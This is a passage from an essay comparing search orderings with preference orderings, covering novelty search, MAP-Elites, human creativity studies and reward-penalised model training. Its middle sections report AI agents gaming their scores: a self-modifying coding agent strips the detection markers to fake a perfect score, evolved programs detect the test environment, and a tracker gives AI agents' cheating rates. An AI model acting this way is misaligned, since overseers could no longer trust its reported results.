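3. Score the robot *x* by its average distance from those neighbours μ₁ to μₖ: ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*x*, μᵢ).
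4. Add the robot to the archive if its score is above a threshold.
5. Copy the highest-scoring robots with small changes, and start again.

Suppose many robots have already stopped in a dead end 40 units from the exit. Under the distance score, the next robot to stop there gets 260, while one that stops in an empty corridor 150 units from the exit gets 150. Under novelty search, the robot in the dead end might score 2 and the one in the corridor 60, so the program builds on the robot in the corridor.

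The experimenters ran each method 40 times on each maze, with up to 250,000 robots per run, and counted a maze as solved when a robot stopped within five units of the exit. As a control, they also gave robots random scores.

| Score | Medium maze solved | Average robots tested | Hard maze solved | Average robots tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 | 35,109 |
| Distance to exit | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 | – |
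| Random | 21 of 40 | – | 4 of 40 | – |

In the hard maze, the distance score worked no better than random numbers. All three methods used NEAT, an evolutionary program that starts with very small networks and gradually adds parts, so the difference in their results came from the score.

Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search had a smaller advantage when they evolved two-legged robots to walk. Over 50 runs, the best robots from novelty search walked an average of 4.04 metres in 15 simulated seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for a search that rewarded distance. The longest walk was 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with the distance-based search. Early robots all fall over, and a distance score favours those that fall furthest forward. A robot that swings its legs back and forth has part of what walking requires, but the distance score doesn't reward that motion if the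 robot falls at once.

The commenter who blamed creative surprises on a bad search ordering would presumably want the search ordering to match the preference ordering more closely. The distance score does almost exactly that. It ranks failed robots by how near they came to succeeding, and the program builds on the near misses, which works terribly in the hard maze.

A better score exists, at least in principle. If you measure the distance to the exit along the corridors instead of through the walls, a robot in the dead end is far from the exit and gets a low score. But to measure it that way, you need to know the route, so you have already solved much of the problem. The engineer with the burning carriage faced the same difficulty in ranking vehicles before anyone had built them.

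A searcher needs to rank candidates by what they are likely to lead to, which may be very different from how good they are now. Weitzman's reservation price is a way to do something like this for closed boxes, but it works only if their contents are independent of each other. Evolution doesn't meet that condition, because every candidate is connected to its descendants.

### Breeding pictures

Picbreeder, a website that opened in 2007, let people breed pictures. A user saw fifteen images, picked the ones she liked, and got a new set of variations on them. She could publish the result, and other users could breed it further. By August 2010 users had published more than 7,500 images, including recognisable faces, cars and butterflies. The site stored each picture as a network of simple mathematical functions that computed the brightness at every point, and used NEAT to vary the networks.

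Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tried to evolve six of these pictures again. They used the same program but replaced the human user with a score for resemblance to the target. They made twenty attempts at each picture, running each attempt for up to 30,000 generations.

All twenty attempts to reproduce a skull failed, although users had reached it in 74 generations. All twenty also failed for a butterfly that had taken users 90 generations, and for an abstract pattern that had taken only five. One attempt out of twenty reproduced an eye, but it took 4,840 generations instead of the original 12. Eleven reproduced a crescent, but their networks used about 20 functions on average, where the original had 7.

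Woolley and Stanley's explanation is that a picture's ancestors often look nothing like it. The skull's ancestors resembled a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. A search that scored pictures by their resemblance to a skull would have discarded them, and a more accurate score might have led it to discard them sooner. The program instead matched the target piece by piece, adding a few functions for each small improvement, which would account for the oversized networks.

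The comparison exaggerates the advantage of having no target, though. An attempt at the skull examined 30,000 × 150 = 4.5 million pictures, while the original line of descent took about 74 × 15 = 1,110. But the original users weren't trying to breed a skull and could have ended up with any of a vast number of recognisable things. The researchers chose the skull as a target afterwards, so the smaller figure doesn't measure how hard it is to reach a target chosen in advance. Woolley and Stanley themselves say that a person who tried to breed the skull again from scratch would almost certainly fail. They suggest judging such programs by whether they regularly produce interesting things, and Picbreeder did well by that standard.

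So the failures are good evidence that resemblance is a poor guide to promising ancestors, but not that people did without preferences. Every picture on the site descends from choices people made because they liked what they saw. The site's records also suggest that quality was a useful guide. The average top-rated picture had 0.37 top-rated children, about four times the figure for pictures in general. Yet most top-rated pictures did not have top-rated parents, so keeping only top-rated pictures would have eliminated the ancestors of most later successes.

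Picbreeder is therefore a fairly clear example of a possibility that Yudkowsky's argument left open. Each user had a preference ordering, but it could change with each new set of pictures, and no single ordering guided the whole process towards the skull. The skull ranked high once it existed, but its ancestors had not had to meet the same standard.

### Do ambitious goals hide their own stepping stones?

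Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, build a general argument on results like these. Anything complicated has to come from simpler things, which they call stepping stones. These usually don't resemble what they lead to, just as our flatworm ancestors don't resemble us. A search that scores candidates by their closeness to the goal therefore tends to miss them. The more ambitious the goal, the more unfamiliar steps lie between it and the starting point, and the less useful the score is for choosing the next step. They conclude that most ambitious objectives "do not illuminate a path to themselves".

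They add that evolution, technology, mathematics and art have no single final goal. If one did, they argue, it would either get stuck because the goal was deceptive or stop producing new things once it reached the goal. The better strategy is to collect things that are new or interesting for their own sake and see where they lead.

Part of this argument is convincing. Nobody in the eighteenth century could have ranked experiments by how close they brought the world to a computer. But even if technology as a whole has no final goal, it doesn't follow that engineers work without goals, and they often reach the ones they set. Strassen's method for multiplying matrices and the faster methods that followed it came from work on a definite problem. Lehman and Stanley accept that individuals have their own goals, and think the variety of those goals helps. This position is more modest than their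 advice to abandon objectives, and easier to defend.

Their own test on 360 randomly generated mazes gives the argument mixed support. Novelty search solved more of the mazes than distance search did, and its performance held up better as they became more complex. But every method did worse on harder mazes, and few mazes with a shortest route longer than 80 steps were reliably solved by any method. Ignoring a specific, distant goal may therefore work better than pursuing it but still not be enough to reach it.

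### Novelty is an ordering too

Critics often object that novelty is just another objective. Lehman and Stanley reply that an objective describes a region of the solution space where the search should go, while novelty favours no region permanently. A place that scores well at first will score badly once enough robots have stopped there.

Despite that difference, novelty search is still optimisation, because in every generation the program ranks the robots and copies those at the top. Its ordering changes as the search goes on and is not the one its user cares about. The maze results therefore count against the claim that the ordering by which we judge solutions must also steer the search, but they don't refute the broader view that creativity involves optimisation.

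Novelty search still needs the user's preference ordering at the end. Lehman and Stanley point out that somebody has to check whether each robot has reached the exit, or the search would never stop. It would keep producing robots that finish in slightly different parts of the maze, which they admit would not impress anybody. This supports Yudkowsky's view that a solution needs a standard to count as one, though the standard is needed only to identify the solution once the search has found it.

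The user also has to decide what counts as a difference, and this choice can help the search a good deal. Recording where a robot stops suits a maze, because the task is to end up at the exit. When Lehman and Stanley recorded only the robot's distance from the exit, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. Robots in different corridors can be equally far from the exit, so the program treated some useful discoveries as repeats.

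Having many ways to be different hampers novelty search in some cases but not others. Lehman and Stanley recorded a robot's position 200 times during its run, which describes its behaviour with 400 numbers, and novelty search still solved the hard maze about as quickly as before. But when they removed two of the outer walls, it succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. A robot could now do something new by driving off in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about the maze. Distance search did no better, succeeding in 2 of 100 runs.

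The walls evidently provided some of the guidance that people usually expect from a goal. Inside them, a robot that keeps doing new things soon has to learn to steer around obstacles. Many creative problems have no such constraints. There are endless ways to write a new sentence, for example, and nearly all of them lead to nothing useful. Simulated worlds have the opposite problem. According to O'Reilly's *Open-endedness*, even evolutionary programs designed for variety soon run out of new things to find.

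*Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (Liapis, Martínez and colleagues, 2013) describes a program that designs spaceships for simple computer games and revises how it measures the difference between them. It first searches for ships that are as different as possible by some initial measure. Then it trains a neural network to summarise those ships in a few numbers, and runs another round of search using those summaries to measure difference. The rules for what counts as a usable ship stay the same throughout.

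The paper connects this to Boden's transformational creativity, but treats the boundary between searching a space and changing its rules as a matter of degree. A painter who always uses the same technique will never produce certain pictures, even though no rule forbids them. A new technique lets the painter produce them without changing the space of possible pictures. If that is right, at least some ideas that seemed impossible were only very low in somebody's search ordering, which favours Yudkowsky's definition. But the paper's example can't show that all of them were, because the system never changed a rule.

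### Looking for surprise

A thing can be new without being surprising. In *Searching for Surprise*, Yannakakis and Liapis imagine players turning over cards one at a time. If every card so far has been different, the players expect another new card, so a repeat of the first card would surprise them even though they have seen it before.

In *Surprise Search*, Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis turned this distinction into a search method and tested it on the same two mazes. Their program groups the robots' stopping places and tracks the centre of each group from one generation to the next. It predicts that each centre will move again by the same amount in the same direction. A robot's score is its distance from the nearest predicted centre.

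Suppose the centre of a group moves from 10 to 14 along a corridor, and the program predicts it will move to 18 next. A robot that stops at 18 scores zero, even if no robot has been there before, while one that goes back to 10 scores 8. Novelty search would tend to score the robot at 18 higher.

Surprise search solved the hard maze in 49 of 50 runs and novelty search in 48. Surprise search needed 21,390 robots on average, novelty search 27,167 and distance search 72,427, with a limit of about 75,000. The difference between the surprise and novelty averages is about 1.7 times its standard error, too small to rule out luck. Gravina and colleagues also gave surprise search an advantage by trying many values for the number of groups on these mazes and keeping the most successful. The safest conclusion is that surprise and novelty search work about equally well, and that both are far better here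 than searching by distance to the exit. Surprise search did badly when the researchers replaced its predictions with random points, so the predictions were helping.

Surprise search uses one half of Yudkowsky's definition to guide the search and the other half to end it. It looks for behaviour that ranks low in its own predictions, and it stops when a robot reaches the maze's exit, which is the test of whether the behaviour is good. The program that designed chess puzzles had to satisfy both conditions at once, and it ended up repeating a single high-scoring puzzle. A search that favours behaviour unlike what it has already produced is much less likely to fail in that way.

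### Keeping the best of every kind

Novelty search applies no selection pressure to improve a solution once it has found one. Quality-diversity methods restore competition, but only between candidates of the same kind. One of the best known is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune described in *Illuminating Search Spaces by Mapping Elites* (2015).

The user first chooses a few features to classify candidates by, which for walking robots might be height and weight. If she divides each into ten ranges, she gets a grid of 100 cells. The program tests a robot, finds the cell for its height and weight, and puts it there if the cell is empty or the robot already in it is slower. Then it picks an occupied cell at random, makes a changed copy of that robot, and tests the copy. A tall, light robot can stay in the grid however slow it is, as long as no other tall, light robot is faster.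 Its descendants may be heavier or shorter, and may be the fastest in another cell.

This sensibly combines two orderings. Robots compete on speed only within their own cell, so the grid preserves stepping stones that would lose an open competition. AlphaEvolve, which found the new way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices, kept an archive of varied programs for much the same reason.

A team that included Mouret and Clune used MAP-Elites to collect thousands of ways for a six-legged robot to walk, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They expected the cell for robots whose feet never touched the ground to stay empty, but the program filled it with a robot that had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows. The story appears in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of first-hand accounts by researchers who evolve programs and simulated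 creatures.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, ran a more recent test with AI agents that rewrite their own code. They started with one coding agent and kept an archive of its working descendants. In each round, the system picked agents from the archive, had them modify themselves, and tested the results. It favoured agents with high scores and those with few descendants. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real software problems, up from 20% at the start. Some of its ancestors had scored worse than their parents, so a system that accepted only improvements would have discarded them.

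When the researchers removed the archive and made the system always modify its latest agent, it improved much less. This is good evidence for keeping old versions, but weaker evidence for keeping a variety of them. A system that always builds on its latest agent has no way to undo a harmful change, so it is fairly easy to beat. A stronger comparison would be a system that always modifies the best agent so far.

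In a side experiment, the researchers also asked the same system to stop agents from pretending to have used software tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program needed to detect the pretence.

### When the score is wrong

The stated ordering is the ranking written into a scoring rule, and the intended ordering is the ranking the rule's author has in mind. In the maze, both have the same best result, because the robot with the highest possible score is the one at the exit. The two orderings had different best results in the side experiment with the coding agents.

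Much of *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* consists of stories of this kind. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of blocks and scored them by their average speed over a short simulation. He hoped for clever limbs or snake-like movements. Many of the creatures instead evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, some turning somersaults on the way down, and so moved quickly for as long as the simulation lasted.

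In another case, researchers used evolution to repair a faulty sorting program, and their test checked whether any items in its output were out of order. The evolved program always returned an empty list, which has no items out of order. Lehman and colleagues compare such results to stories about a genie who grants exactly what someone asked for.

Whether these results count as creative surprises depends on whose orderings we use. Sims wanted creatures that could move about, and a falling tower is close to worthless for that, so it was a failure by his own preference ordering. It ranks high in the stated ordering, but it was probably not low in the program's search ordering. Growing taller takes a few simple changes, while working legs need many parts that move together, so the program was likely to reach towers first. The tower meets both of Yudkowsky's conditions only if we combine the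 scoring rule's ordering with Sims's expectations.

No one person had that combination. An accountant's new way of cheating investors at least benefits the accountant, but Sims's scoring rule did not express what anybody wanted. When people call such results creative, they are probably adopting the rule for a moment, as they would the rules of a riddle, and admiring how neatly the tower satisfies it. They don't need to do this with the elbow-walking robot, because the researchers did want a way to walk for every pattern of foot contact. They got one that they had thought impossible, so for them it was a creative surprise in the full sense.

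We can't use the collection to estimate how often programs exploit a badly written score, because people contributed the stories they found most memorable. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), from the security company Gray Swan, reports cheating rates for current AI agents across 25 scenarios. They range from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

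A surprise like the falling tower exposes a mistake in the preference ordering that somebody wrote down, which isn't the fault the commenter had in mind. The search itself worked well. In the maze, a thorough enough search would eventually reach the exit even with the distance score, but a more thorough search for speed might only have given Sims taller towers. Novelty search wouldn't have helped him much either, since the same score would still have chosen the winner.

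The usual remedy is to correct the score, as Sims did by letting the creatures settle before he measured their speed. But one correction may not be enough. In another story from the collection, the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied faster than its parent. The population eventually sped up anyway, because programs had evolved that did not copy themselves when given the test environment's inputs. Ofria then changed the inputs so that the two environments matched. The programs that spread next used their faster routines only some of the time, at random, so some still passed the test.

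## How people search for ideas and choose among them

An evolutionary program can record every candidate it tries, so researchers can compare the order of its search with the scores it gave. People keep no such record. Psychologists' closest substitute is the alternative uses task, in which people list as many uses as they can for an ordinary object such as a brick. The order of the list roughly reflects a person's search ordering, and ratings of the ideas, by judges or by the person who had them, can stand in for a preference ordering.

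### Are later ideas better?

Beaty and Silvia (2012), in *Why do ideas get more creative across time*, gave 133 students ten minutes to type unusual uses for a brick and told them to be creative. Three raters scored every idea from 1 to 5 for novelty, remoteness and cleverness, without knowing who had typed it or when. The students typed 13.6 ideas on average, most of them in the first few minutes. The ratings rose with time and then levelled off. Psychologists call this the serial order effect and have found it many times since 1957.

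The traditional explanation is that the word "brick" first brings to mind things closely connected with bricks, such as walls, and only later more distant ones. Beaty and Silvia think deliberate control matters too. They cite a study by Gilhooly and colleagues in which people thought aloud during the task. About 97% began by recalling uses they already knew. Many never did anything else, but those who switched to another strategy, such as imagining the object taken apart, had more creative ideas. (Several people just repeated the object's name to themselves and hoped.)

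Beaty and Silvia's evidence for control is that the tendency for later ideas to be more creative than earlier ones weakened as students' intelligence test scores rose. The highest scorers' first ideas were about as creative as their last. These students don't seem to have been silently rejecting obvious ideas before answering, because they took no longer than other students to type their first answer.

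Most of the students started with their dullest ideas, even though they knew they were supposed to be creative. This gives only limited support to the commenter who blamed creative surprises on a bad search ordering, because the effect is much smaller than its reputation suggests. Barbot, Van den Noortgate and Said-Metwaly (2026), in *"Robust" but Tiny*, analysed about 4,750 uses that 202 people had listed for a garbage bag, a paperclip and a rope. An idea's position in the list explained 2.35% of the variation in judges' ratings, a correlation of about 0.15. At that correlation, the later of two randomly chosen ideas would get the higher rating roughly 55% of the time. Beaty and Silvia's result converts to about 5% of the variation.

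The size of the effect also depends on how researchers measure creativity. It was 3.5% when Barbot and colleagues scored ideas by how few other people had them, and 0.1% when they used a computer's estimate of how distant the idea was from the object. Scoring by rarity may exaggerate the effect because a few uses occur to nearly everyone immediately, so very low scores cluster at the start of people's lists. The effect also doesn't seem to be a stable trait, since people whose ideas improved strongly for one object did not reliably improve as much for another.

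If people produced ideas in the order judges ranked them, the ratings would fall from the first idea to the last, and if order were unrelated to merit, they would stay flat. The ratings actually rise slightly, so for most people the order in which ideas arrive is close to uninformative and a little worse than a random order at putting the best ideas first. Even the most intelligent students' ratings only stayed flat. Their ideas were better from the start, but they still didn't produce the best ones first.

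People who have more ideas don't necessarily have better ones. Gonthier and Besançon (2024), in *It Is Not Always Better to Have More Ideas*, gave 595 people four idea-listing tasks. According to Barbot and colleagues' summary, people who listed fewer ideas were more original at every position in the list. Those who listed many improved more as they went on but never caught up.

The quality of ideas does fall over time when people have time to sort them before sharing. Barbot and colleagues describe an experiment by Ahn and colleagues in which people thought of ideas alone and then shared them with a group. The quality of the shared ideas peaked early and then declined, perhaps because people wanted to impress the others. So people know something about which of their ideas are good, but they seem to learn this only after having the ideas, too late to affect the order in which they had them.

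It remains unclear whether later ideas are also better overall. Beaty and Silvia's raters scored novelty, remoteness and cleverness, but not whether the proposed uses for a brick would work. Measures based on rarity or distance do not assess usefulness at all. These studies therefore measure novelty well but hardly measure usefulness, which the standard definition of creativity also requires.

### A walk, a value and a choice

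In *How Subjective Idea Valuation Energizes and Guides Creative Idea Generation*, Lopez-Persem, Moreno-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) at the Paris Brain Institute tried to measure the two orderings separately, using word associations. They showed 69 people 62 words each. In one round people gave the first word that came to mind, and in the other they looked for a distant but understandable association. The participants then rated about 200 word pairs, their own and other people's, for how much they liked each pair, how original it was and how well the words fitted together.

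The group's model has three parts. An explorer wanders from word to word, a valuator estimates how much the person would like each word the explorer reaches, and a selector picks the answer.

**The valuator.** The researchers fitted twelve formulas to each person's ratings and compared how well they did, with a penalty for complexity. The winner was

liking = [α × originality^δ + (1 − α) × fit^δ]^(1/δ).

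The weight α measures how much a person cares about originality. It averaged 0.43, so people cared slightly more about fit. The exponent δ averaged 0.62. A value of 1 would make liking an ordinary weighted average, while values near 0 bring it close to multiplication. With the average figures, liking is 60 for a pair that scores 60 on both qualities, about 53 for one that scores 90 for originality and 30 for fit, and about 61 for one with those scores reversed.

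This measured preference ordering differs from the textbook definition of creativity. Simonton argued for multiplying originality and usefulness, so that a completely unoriginal idea would be worth nothing. The fitted formula still gives a liking of 40 to a completely unoriginal pair that fits perfectly.

**The explorer.** Nobody can observe the words a person considers and rejects, so the researchers simulated them. They built a network from a large French database of word associations, added their participants' answers, and had a program move from word to word for up to 18 steps without repeating any. In one version it chose each step at random. In others it favoured common associations, or words the person would find original, fitting or likeable. The researchers then calculated how likely each walk was to pass through the answers the person had given.

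The walk that followed common associations did best. It reached people's first associations with probability 0.30 and their creative ones with 0.05. Favouring likeable words did not improve on it.

Lopez-Persem and colleagues then tested what best predicts which word people choose from those on such a walk. For first associations, it was how well the word fitted. For creative answers, it was how much people liked the word, which predicted the choice better than originality alone, fit alone, the sum of the two, or the order in which the words came up on the walk.

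They developed the explorer and selector with 46 of the participants and tested the complete model on the other 23. The model reproduced the main patterns, including longer delays before rarer answers. The average position of a person's creative answers on the simulated walk also correlated at 0.72 with the person's actual response time.

If the model is right, people search by following common associations and choose by how much they like what they find, much as Yudkowsky's definition supposes. A creative answer is then a word that common associations reach late and that the person likes a great deal. But the evidence for the choice is better than the evidence about the search. The walk finds the creative answer only one time in twenty, so it is a crude model of how people search. The test of a walk that steers towards words the person likes was also rather unfair, because the program had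 to estimate how much people would like words they had never rated. It based these estimates on how common each association was, and they had a correlation of only 0.24 with people's real ratings. A walk based on such poor estimates could fail even if people do steer towards words they like, and the researchers leave that possibility open.

People gave creative answers faster when they liked them more. Lopez-Persem and colleagues take this as a sign that liking an idea helps people produce it faster. But people rated the answers after giving them, so they may have come to like an answer partly because it came easily.

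Battistello, Moreno-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) extended the group's work beyond words in *Subjective valuation as a domain-general process in creative thinking*. They had 73 people produce word associations, uses for objects, and drawings, then rate them. They found that one formula, with the same parameters, described how people valued all three.

### Does liking steer the search?

A 2026 preprint, *How Individuals Efficiently Search for Creative Concepts*, makes part of the search observable. Participants looking for uses for an object saw one concept in the centre of a display. They could move to one of four others or select the central one to develop into an idea. The researchers fitted a value model to people's ratings of the concepts, a walk model to their moves, and a selection model to their decisions to stop and develop a concept.

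In the value model, the weights on novelty and appropriateness depended heavily on the task. When 61 people looked for creative uses, novelty had a weight of 0.67 and appropriateness 0.30. When the same people looked for ordinary uses, the weights were 0.15 and 0.81. So people don't apply one fixed preference ordering to every problem, and a sentence of instructions is enough to reverse which quality matters more to them.

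The walk and selection models give a probability to each thing a person might do next. A better model gives higher probabilities, and so lower surprisal, to the choices people actually made, so models can be compared by surprisal. The table, calculated from the preprint's fit scores, shows how much the surprisal of people's choices fell when a model used the value of the concepts instead of random numbers.

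| What the model predicts | Fall in surprisal |
|---|---|
| Selecting a concept, first experiment | 38% |
| Selecting a concept, second experiment | 2.3% |
| Moving to another concept, second experiment | 0.6% |

In both experiments, value predicted selection better than either novelty or appropriateness alone. It also predicted moves during the search better than any rival predictor, including distance in meaning, which contradicts the Paris group's finding that liking plays no detectable part in the search. But the improvement is tiny: random guessing among four concepts gives the right one a probability of 25%, and the value model raises this to about 25.2%. Both studies therefore suggest that any effect of liking on the search is hard to detect.

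The preprint uses simulations to explore stronger steering. A program walked through 1,004 concepts, moving only between near neighbours. Its chance of moving to a concept of value *V* was proportional to e^(*V*/*T*), where *T* is a "temperature" that controls randomness. If two concepts have values of 0.8 and 0.6, the better one is about 1.2 times as likely to come next at a temperature of 1, and 7.4 times as likely at 0.1. At 0.01, the worse one has practically no chance. The program's walks best matched the concepts in people's own answers at moderate temperatures. At very low temperatures, they sometimes matched worse than a random walk.

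The preprint attributes the drop to settling too early on whatever is locally best, as the maze robots did. That may be so, but the simulations measured how closely the results resembled people's answers. They show that people don't search greedily, but not whether greedy search would produce worse ideas. *An Entropy Modulation Theory of Creative Exploration* makes the related proposal that more creative people differ from others in how they control the randomness of their search through memory.

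Individual differences fit the three-part account reasonably well. People who gave novelty more weight produced uses that raters found more novel (a correlation of 0.33), and people with a lower threshold for selecting a concept had more ideas (0.45). Those who often made deliberate jumps to unrelated concepts covered fewer kinds of use, which counts against the common advice to force random jumps. These findings need confirmation because the researchers collected the first experiment's data before registering any plan, and their plan for the second didn't specify these predictions.

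### Choosing the wrong idea

An idea can also fail because the person who has it, or someone who could fund it, ranks it too low. Simonton's formula includes a term for the expectation that an idea will prove useful, and several experiments suggest that this expectation is often wrong.

Blair and Mumford (2007), in *Errors in Idea Evaluation*, asked 165 students to act as advisers to a charitable foundation that wanted to expand in new and useful directions. The students chose between 72 pairs of proposals that other students had written. They picked original ideas 40% of the time, risky ideas 41%, and ideas in line with social norms 57%, compared with an average of 48% across qualities.

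Blair and Mumford conclude that people have a marked disdain for originality. But each original proposal competed with an unoriginal one that had some other strength, such as being likely to succeed. People who chose the unoriginal proposal may have been giving sensible weight to that strength. Their choice was an error only when judged by the foundation's stated aim, which included usefulness as well as novelty.

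In *Effects of Problem Scope and Creativity Instructions on Idea Generation and Selection* (2014), participants selected more creative ideas only if the researchers had asked for creativity instead of personal relevance. So when people seem to misjudge ideas, they are sometimes using a different preference ordering from the experimenter's.

That can't be the whole explanation, because people also do badly when they know that creativity is the criterion. *Greater psychological distance better creative idea selection* (2025) notes that earlier studies often found people's choices no better than chance. In *The effect of rank-ordering strategy on creative idea selection performance*, Zhu, Ritter and Dijksterhuis (2021) tested whether a different procedure would help. Over four experiments, people ranked ten ideas for creativity by repeatedly picking the best, repeatedly removing the worst, or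 comparing them in pairs. The top-ranked idea was equally creative whichever method they used, and a statistical analysis favoured the conclusion that the method makes no difference. People probably choose badly because of how they judge each idea, which none of these procedures changes.

People are biased when they judge their own ideas. In studies that Barbot and colleagues cite, self-ratings rose more steeply over the course of a list of ideas than originality scores did, perhaps because people took effort as a sign of quality. *Semantic Memory Structure and Self-Evaluation of Creativity* also found that self-ratings did not always match objective performance.

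Berg (2019) tested whether people can predict how good a rough idea will be after more work. As Walsh (2019) describes the experiments for Stanford's business school, participants thought of three solutions to a problem, such as how to stop people falling asleep in self-driving cars. They ranked the solutions by promise and then developed one. Experts and consumers judged the results. The rankings held up when participants had spent only a little time on development, but when they had spent longer, the ideas they had ranked second were judged the most creative.

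Berg's explanation is that the second idea tended to be more abstract. People can see the merits of a concrete idea immediately, whereas an abstract idea looks vague at first but has more room to improve. When he had people ask why an idea was good instead of how, they became better at spotting the most promising idea.

As with the maze robots, a candidate's present quality was a poor guide to what it could become. Berg's result is unusual because the mistake was regular. An outsider who knew nothing about car safety could have improved the choice just by recommending the idea ranked second to anyone with plenty of time. The misranking was therefore a real misuse of information, but it was a fault in evaluation. The participants had already found the better idea, so a better search ordering would not have helped them. The rule is also narrow, because Berg expects that with ten or twenty ideas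 the most promising would be somewhere in the top half, below first place.

### Does being surprised help?

Surprise can result from creative work, and it might also cause it, if an unexpected experience disrupts the order in which people usually search for ideas. In 2012 Simone Ritter and colleagues put people in a virtual room where objects violated the laws of physics. In a simple listing task afterwards, these people gave answers that covered more categories than did people who had walked around a normal room or only watched a film of the strange events. Making a sandwich in the wrong order had a similar effect.

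Małgorzata Gocłowska and colleagues found in 2014 that pictures of people in surprising places, such as an Inuit man in a desert, improved the creative performance of participants who were comfortable with disorder but worsened that of participants who liked structure.

These experiments offer the commenter some indirect support. If a few minutes of strangeness can widen a search, then people's normal searches are narrower than they need to be. But covering more categories doesn't necessarily mean having better ideas. A wider search also wastes effort, because most of what lies outside a person's habits is useless, and a short listing task in a laboratory doesn't reveal that waste.

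### Finding the problem

In every experiment described above, somebody else chose the problem. In 1988, Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, and the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi disputed whether this leaves out the most important part of creativity.

Simon held that creative thinking is ordinary problem solving. In his view, people search through possibilities, using rules of thumb to decide where to look, and great discoveries are harder than small ones but not different in kind. His evidence included BACON, a program he developed with Pat Langley and others, which used simple rules to rediscover several scientific laws from data. If one quantity rose as another fell, BACON multiplied them. If they rose together, it divided one by the other. It stopped when it found a quantity that stayed constant.

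The program can reach Kepler's third law this way. It starts with a planet's distance from the sun, *D*, and the time it takes to go round, *P*, both set to 1 for the Earth. For Jupiter, *D* is 5.2 and *P* is 11.86. Both have risen, so the program divides them to get *D*/*P*, which falls from 1 to 0.44. Since *D* rises as *D*/*P* falls, it multiplies them to get *D*²/*P*, which rises from 1 to 2.28. *D*²/*P* also rises as *D*/*P* falls, so it multiplies those two. The result, *D*³/*P*², is 1 for both planets, as Kepler's law requires.

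Csikszentmihalyi objected that the program's designers had done the creative part. They knew there was a law to find and supplied only the two relevant quantities, whereas Kepler had to decide for himself that the question was worth years of his life. In an earlier study, Csikszentmihalyi and Jacob Getzels gave art students a table of objects and asked each student for a still life. The students who handled more objects and kept rearranging them, instead of settling quickly on something to draw, made pictures that experts judged more original.

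Simon answered that finding a problem is also a search, through possible problems instead of possible solutions. This is a fair reply as far as it goes. A scientist does pass over many questions before settling on one, and could rank them by how important and how manageable they look. The art students, too, were trying out arrangements and rejecting some. But a search through problems needs its own preference ordering, and if that ordering came from a further search, one could ask the same question again. At some point the person has to start from an interest that no search supplied. Simon can accept this, since he never claimed that people choose all their goals by search. It does limit what his programs demonstrate. BACON shows that search can be enough once somebody has set the problem, and it leaves open how much of Kepler's achievement came before that point. (Some artists deny having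 any goal in advance, which is a stronger objection.)

### Surprising combinations in science

Laboratory tasks last minutes and produce nothing of consequence. In a 2023 paper, Feng Shi and James Evans looked for creative surprises in tens of millions of scientific papers and patents. They built a model that predicts which combinations of topics, and of cited journals, will appear in new work, and they counted a combination as surprising if the model gave it a low probability. The model's probabilities are close to a search ordering for science as a whole, estimated from past work.

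Surprising work was much more likely to be among the top 10% by citations. In an earlier version of the paper, the improbability of a combination predicted up to half of the likelihood of outsized citations or major awards. If citations are a rough measure of value, science keeps producing ideas that rank high in its preference ordering but come late in the order in which scientists search.

The data can't show whether science is searching badly and researchers should try more unlikely combinations, as the commenter would conclude, because they include only completed and published work. Suppose 100 attempts at conventional projects lead to 80 papers, 8 of which become hits, while 100 attempts at surprising combinations lead to 10 papers, 3 of which become hits. The surprising papers are three times as likely to be hits (30% against 10%), but the conventional projects produce more hits per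 attempt (8% against 3%). A database of papers would look the same if the surprising ones had come from far fewer attempts, which would make their success rate per attempt much higher.

Even a complete record of failures would not show whether a long shot was worth trying unless it included the costs, because, as with Pandora's boxes, that depends on the cost as well as the prize. Other researchers may also cite a paper partly because it is unusual, so a measure of value based on citations may already include some of the paper's surprise.

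Shi and Evans also found that surprising advances came most often from researchers who took their methods into a distant field and published for its readers. The methods may have been routine to the newcomers and improbable only to researchers already in the field. Pelton and Hesse differed in the same way over their water wheel. Researchers in a field would be at fault if they regularly ignored outside methods that were cheap to test and, given what they knew, likely to work. To find out whether this happens, we would need records of the projects researchers considered, what they expected of each, and what each would have cost.

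## Language models trained on human preferences

Scientists rarely record the projects they considered and dropped, but researchers can measure a language model's search ordering by repeating a request many times. This lets them estimate the probability the model gives to each possible answer.

Developers usually train a new model further so that people will like its answers. In a common method, raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The second model gives each answer a score, called its reward, and the first model learns to produce answers with high rewards. This method is meant to build a preference ordering into a search ordering, which is roughly what the commenter who blamed creative surprises on bad search would recommend.

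### How rewards change probabilities

Training for reward alone is risky, because a program that pursues a flawed score may find the equivalent of Sims's falling towers. Developers therefore often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. Let p₀(*y*) be the original probability of an answer *y*, p(*y*) its new probability and r(*y*) its reward. The aim is to maximise

Σ p(*y*) r(*y*) − β Σ p(*y*) ln [p(*y*)/p₀(*y*)].

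The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Tsao and colleagues used to measure learning, and β sets the size of the penalty. To find the best p, define a third distribution,

p\*(*y*) = p₀(*y*) e^(r(*y*)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging this gives r(*y*) = β ln [p\*(*y*)/p₀(*y*)] + β ln Z. If you substitute that for the reward, the terms in p₀ cancel, and the quantity to maximise becomes

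β ln Z − β Σ p(*y*) ln [p(*y*)/p\*(*y*)].

Training can't change the first term. The remaining sum is the divergence of p from p\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. The best the model can do is therefore to match p\*, so

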